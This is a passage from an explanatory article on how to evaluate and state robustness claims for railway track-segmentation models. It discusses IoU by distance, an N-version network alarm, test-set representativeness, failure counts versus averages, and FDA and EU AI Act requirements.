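*A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* contains a similar result for laser scans, where most points also lie close to the train. On the validation data, the baseline model's IoU for tracks was 82.9% overall, but it fell from 86.8% within 20 m to 7.8% between 80 and 100 m. The paper proposes weighting each distance band equally, which lowers the average to 56.5%. That is a better guide to long-range performance, although a system that must stop within 96 m would still need a separate minimum score for the furthest band.

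For a system like RailSafeNet, a suitable failure floor might require the mask to contain the whole track up to the stopping distance, with the edge of the zone within 10 cm of its true position. Stopping distance increases with speed, so the same mask could pass at 20 km/h and fail at 50 km/h.

### Errors that the train can catch

A bad mask is less dangerous if the train detects it and slows down. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) borrows a method from traditional safety engineering, in which several different programs perform the same task and the system compares their results. Three neural networks segment the track the train is on in the same camera image. Their target includes the space between the rails, so the scores are for a wide object.

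The two better networks averaged an IoU of about 0.95 on 2,328 test images, and more than half of their masks scored above 0.98. Hardly any masks scored below 0.80, but a few from each network scored between 0 and 0.02. Some wrong masks also had complete confidence. In one dark tunnel, a network found no track but still had a confidence of 1.0. The study reports 10 such errors for two of the networks and 5 for the third.

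To catch them, the system combines the three masks and calculates a confidence score for the result. It then multiplies this score by the average IoU of the three pairs of masks. If the product is below 0.56, the train should slow down or stop. Suppose two networks produce identical masks and the third finds nothing. The pairs have IoUs of 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33, so the product is below 0.56 however confident the networks are.

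But if all three networks make the same mistake, they agree perfectly and the alarm doesn't go off. They share their training data and camera, which makes shared mistakes more likely, and the study recommends varying both. Like IoU, the alarm is also insensitive to errors at long range. If one network loses the track beyond 50 m and the other two don't, the average agreement is still about 0.99.

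The study set its threshold at 0.56, where the curve for the average IoU of accepted masks crosses a curve based on the share of images rejected. This crossing point has no direct connection to danger. The study assumes that masks with a higher IoU contain fewer safety-critical errors, because it couldn't measure offsets on the ground from single photographs, but it concludes that IoU isn't sufficient on its own. A more useful figure for safety would be the rate of undetected failures, meaning images where the mask is below the failure floor and the alarm doesn't sound. Evaluators should also report how often the alarm stops the train unnecessarily, since a system that rejects every mask has no undetected failures.

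### Whether the test scenes represent operation

A model can do well on one set of scenes and fail on the next, as *A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* found with buffer stops. The baseline model's other scores show how hard this would have been to predict:

| Class | Validation IoU | Test IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer stop | 93.9% | 0.5% |
| Train | 86.4% | 59.9% |
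| Track | 82.9% | 81.3% |
| Catenary pole | 47.4% | 71.0% |
| Average of all eight classes | 74.5% | 64.6% |
| Average without buffer stops | 71.7% | 73.7% |

On the validation data, buffer stops scored higher than every class except background. A developer looking for weaknesses would have started with the poles that carry the overhead wires, but the score for poles rose by 24 points in the test. The other seven classes improved by two points on average, so a test without buffer stops would have suggested that the model coped well with new scenes.

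If the test set contains only a few buffer stops, the result is a poor estimate of how often the model would miss them elsewhere, but it is still enough to show that the validation score didn't carry over to the test set.

The same study shows that many frames can contain little variety. One of its modified models lost 11.6 points for people between 40 and 60 m away on the test data. The paper links this to repeated scans of one person standing still, which let small errors on that person add up over many frames.

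The N-version study has a different problem with its test images, which all come from videos of one Norwegian railway, the Nordland line. The videos cover all four seasons, but the networks also trained on images from that line. The study also used the test images to choose its thresholds, which tends to make its results on them look better. The study says that most of the images were simple and calls for tests on more complex scenes.

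In the 200-scene example, the premise holds only if the dry scenes represent the railway and the simulated rain represents real rain. Because simulators differ so much in how far they lower scores, the evaluator would need at least some photographs taken in real rain to check the simulation. The evaluator should also choose the test lines before training and keep their images from the developers.

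If the test has a different mix of day and night scenes from the railway, the evaluator can reweight the results. Suppose the model fails in 2% of daytime scenes and 40% of night scenes. A test with 5% night scenes gives a failure rate of 3.9%, but the reweighted rate for a railway that runs half its trains at night is 21%. Reweighting cannot give a failure rate for snow if no test scene contains snow.

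### An average, a share or every scene

"Rain barely changes the IoU" can be a claim about the average, about most scenes or about all of them. These claims need different evidence, and the 200-scene data support some but not others:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rain lowers the average IoU by less than 0.02 | An interval for the mean change that stays within a margin set in advance | Supported |
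| Rain pushes fewer than 5% of scenes below the floor | A count of new failures in independent scenes, with an upper confidence limit | Supported, with an upper limit of 4.5% |
| Fewer than 5% of scenes are below the floor in rain | A count of all failures in rain, with an upper confidence limit | Not supported, with an upper limit of 7.7% |
| Rain pushes no scene below the floor | A proof that covers every scene and every pattern of rain | False, because four scenes fell below it |

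The two claims about 5% of scenes differ because five of the nine scenes below the floor in the rain were already below it without rain. The number of new failures measures the effect of rain, but the total matters more for operating the train, since a bad mask is just as bad whatever caused it. Nine failures in 200 scenes is a rate of 4.5%. If that is the true rate, confirming the claim about the total would take well over 4,000 independent scenes, because 4.5% is so close to 5%.

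A claim that includes a percentage must also specify what it is a percentage of. A camera system that produces ten masks a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 2% failure rate means 720 bad masks an hour. Software that compares successive masks could ignore most of them if they are scattered, but if they all come from the same stretch of track, the train travels for 72 seconds without a usable mask. A test on separate photographs can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator also needs to use continuous video and measure how long each failure lasts.

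No test on a sample of scenes can establish a claim about every scene. Testing 2,995 scenes without a failure rules out only failure rates above 0.1%, which would still allow 36 bad masks an hour. A mathematical proof would need an exact description of every image that rain could produce, and no such description exists for real weather. A developer can instead claim robustness for a share of scenes and add safeguards for the rest, such as a second sensor or an alarm that slows the train.

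### The case for averages

Averages are still useful in a robustness claim because they reflect the score of every scene. A failure count includes a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 but misses a fall from 0.95 to 0.51. An average would therefore reveal a general decline that stopped just above the floor.

Averages also vary less between training runs than worst-image scores do, as Wang and colleagues found. They are therefore useful for comparing models during development, when a team needs to know quickly whether a change has helped. A failure count from 200 scenes would often be too small to tell two similar models apart.

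The model with the smaller average loss can also be the more dangerous one. Suppose one model loses 0.50 in four of 200 scenes and nothing in the other 196, while a second loses 0.02 in every scene. The first has the smaller average loss, 0.01 against 0.02. If its four losses are missing stretches of nearby track and the second model only draws the rails slightly too thick, the second is safer. If the second model misses the distant track in every scene, it may be the more dangerous of the two. The averages are the same in both cases, so they should be reported with a failure count and a description of the errors.

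### Precise about what?

The easiest premise to satisfy is that the estimate is precise, because an evaluator can usually add scenes. André and colleagues found that reliable intervals required between a few dozen and several thousand cases, depending on the metric and how a study summarises its scores.

But a narrow interval doesn't support the other premises. If IoU had a standard deviation of 0.10 between images and the images were independent, the average over the 2,328 test images in the N-version study would have a margin of about ±0.004. That interval wouldn't show that a few masks had almost no overlap, or how large the errors were on the ground.

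### What official texts require

Draft guidance from the FDA, the US medical regulator, recommends that developers of medical devices that use AI report a confidence interval for every performance estimate and separate results for important subgroups, such as age groups, hospitals or types of equipment. Under the guidance, test data should be independent of the training data, for example from completely different hospitals, and developers shouldn't have access to the test data. For a railway, the equivalents would be separate results for night and heavy rain, and test scenes from lines that the developers haven't seen.

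André and colleagues write that the FDA requires confidence intervals, but the FDA's draft guidance is nonbinding and uses the word "should". When the FDA announced the draft in January 2025, it was not final and not yet for implementation (Federal Register, 2025).

The EU's AI Act is a binding law, but its requirements are less specific. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. In the instructions for use, developers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backup systems or fail-safe plans. The N-version system is an example of such redundancy.

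Article 15 sets no minimum score and doesn't mention confidence intervals or failure rates. A developer who declared only an average IoU might therefore satisfy the duty to declare accuracy, but not necessarily the duty to make the system resilient. The article leaves methods of measurement to future work, which the European Commission must encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

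Article 15 doesn't apply directly to trains. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an AI system that prevents train collisions and derailments as an example of a safety component. Such a component is high-risk if the product also has to undergo an independent conformity assessment. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* places the directive on rail interoperability in Section B, one of the Act's two groups of product laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, leaves only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 in force for products in that section, with a few conditional exceptions.

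Article 15 can still apply to trains indirectly. An addition to the rail directive, given on the European Commission's *Article 106* page, requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it adopts certain further rules under that directive for AI safety components. How much of Article 15 will apply to trains depends on those rules.

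The July amendment also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Trains won't automatically be subject to Article 15's requirements from the 2028 date, because they fall under Section B, where the article doesn't apply directly.

The version of the rail directive published by the European Union (2020) excludes metros, trams and light rail vehicles. Article 106 therefore wouldn't extend the requirements to RailSafeNet, even if a manufacturer connected it to a tram's brakes, as Valach and Gruber suggest for the future.

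EN 50716:2023, a core European standard for railway software, discusses the challenges of machine learning but has no detailed requirements for it, according to the N-version study. The standard defines four safety integrity levels plus a basic level, with stricter requirements for more critical functions. The study was part of CertML, a German research project on certifying machine-learning controls for safety-critical uses. It concludes that developers still need to show that the individual networks meet even basic integrity levels, and to work out how a system of several networks fits into a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate.

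None of these texts sets a score below which a rail mask counts as a failure. The developer has to derive that threshold from how the train uses the mask and justify it to whoever approves the train.

### The claim rewritten

"IoU fell by only 0.01, so the model is robust" leaves out the conditions, the spread of the results and the meaning of "robust". If the 200 scenes are independent and the evaluator set the floor before testing, the data support this claim:

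> We tested one fixed version of the model on 200 scenes from one railway, before and after adding simulated rain. The average IoU for rails fell by 0.01 (95% confidence interval: 0.0002 to 0.020). IoU stayed the same in 196 scenes and fell from 0.85 to 0.35 in the other four. Nine scenes scored below 0.50, our threshold for failure, after we added rain, compared with five before. We are 95% confident that this rain would push no more than 4.5% of similar scenes below the threshold. We did not test real rain, other railways or the train's response to a bad mask.

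If the scenes came from ten journeys, the evaluator would have to recalculate both the interval and the 4.5% limit by journey. The floor of 0.50 is also a placeholder until someone has checked which errors would endanger the train. An evaluator who has inspected the four masks could add, for example, that two missed the track ahead and two placed it 35 mm to the side.

Even an abstract can include the failures in a sentence or two: "Simulated rain lowered average rail IoU by 0.01. In four of 200 scenes, IoU fell from 0.85 to 0.35."
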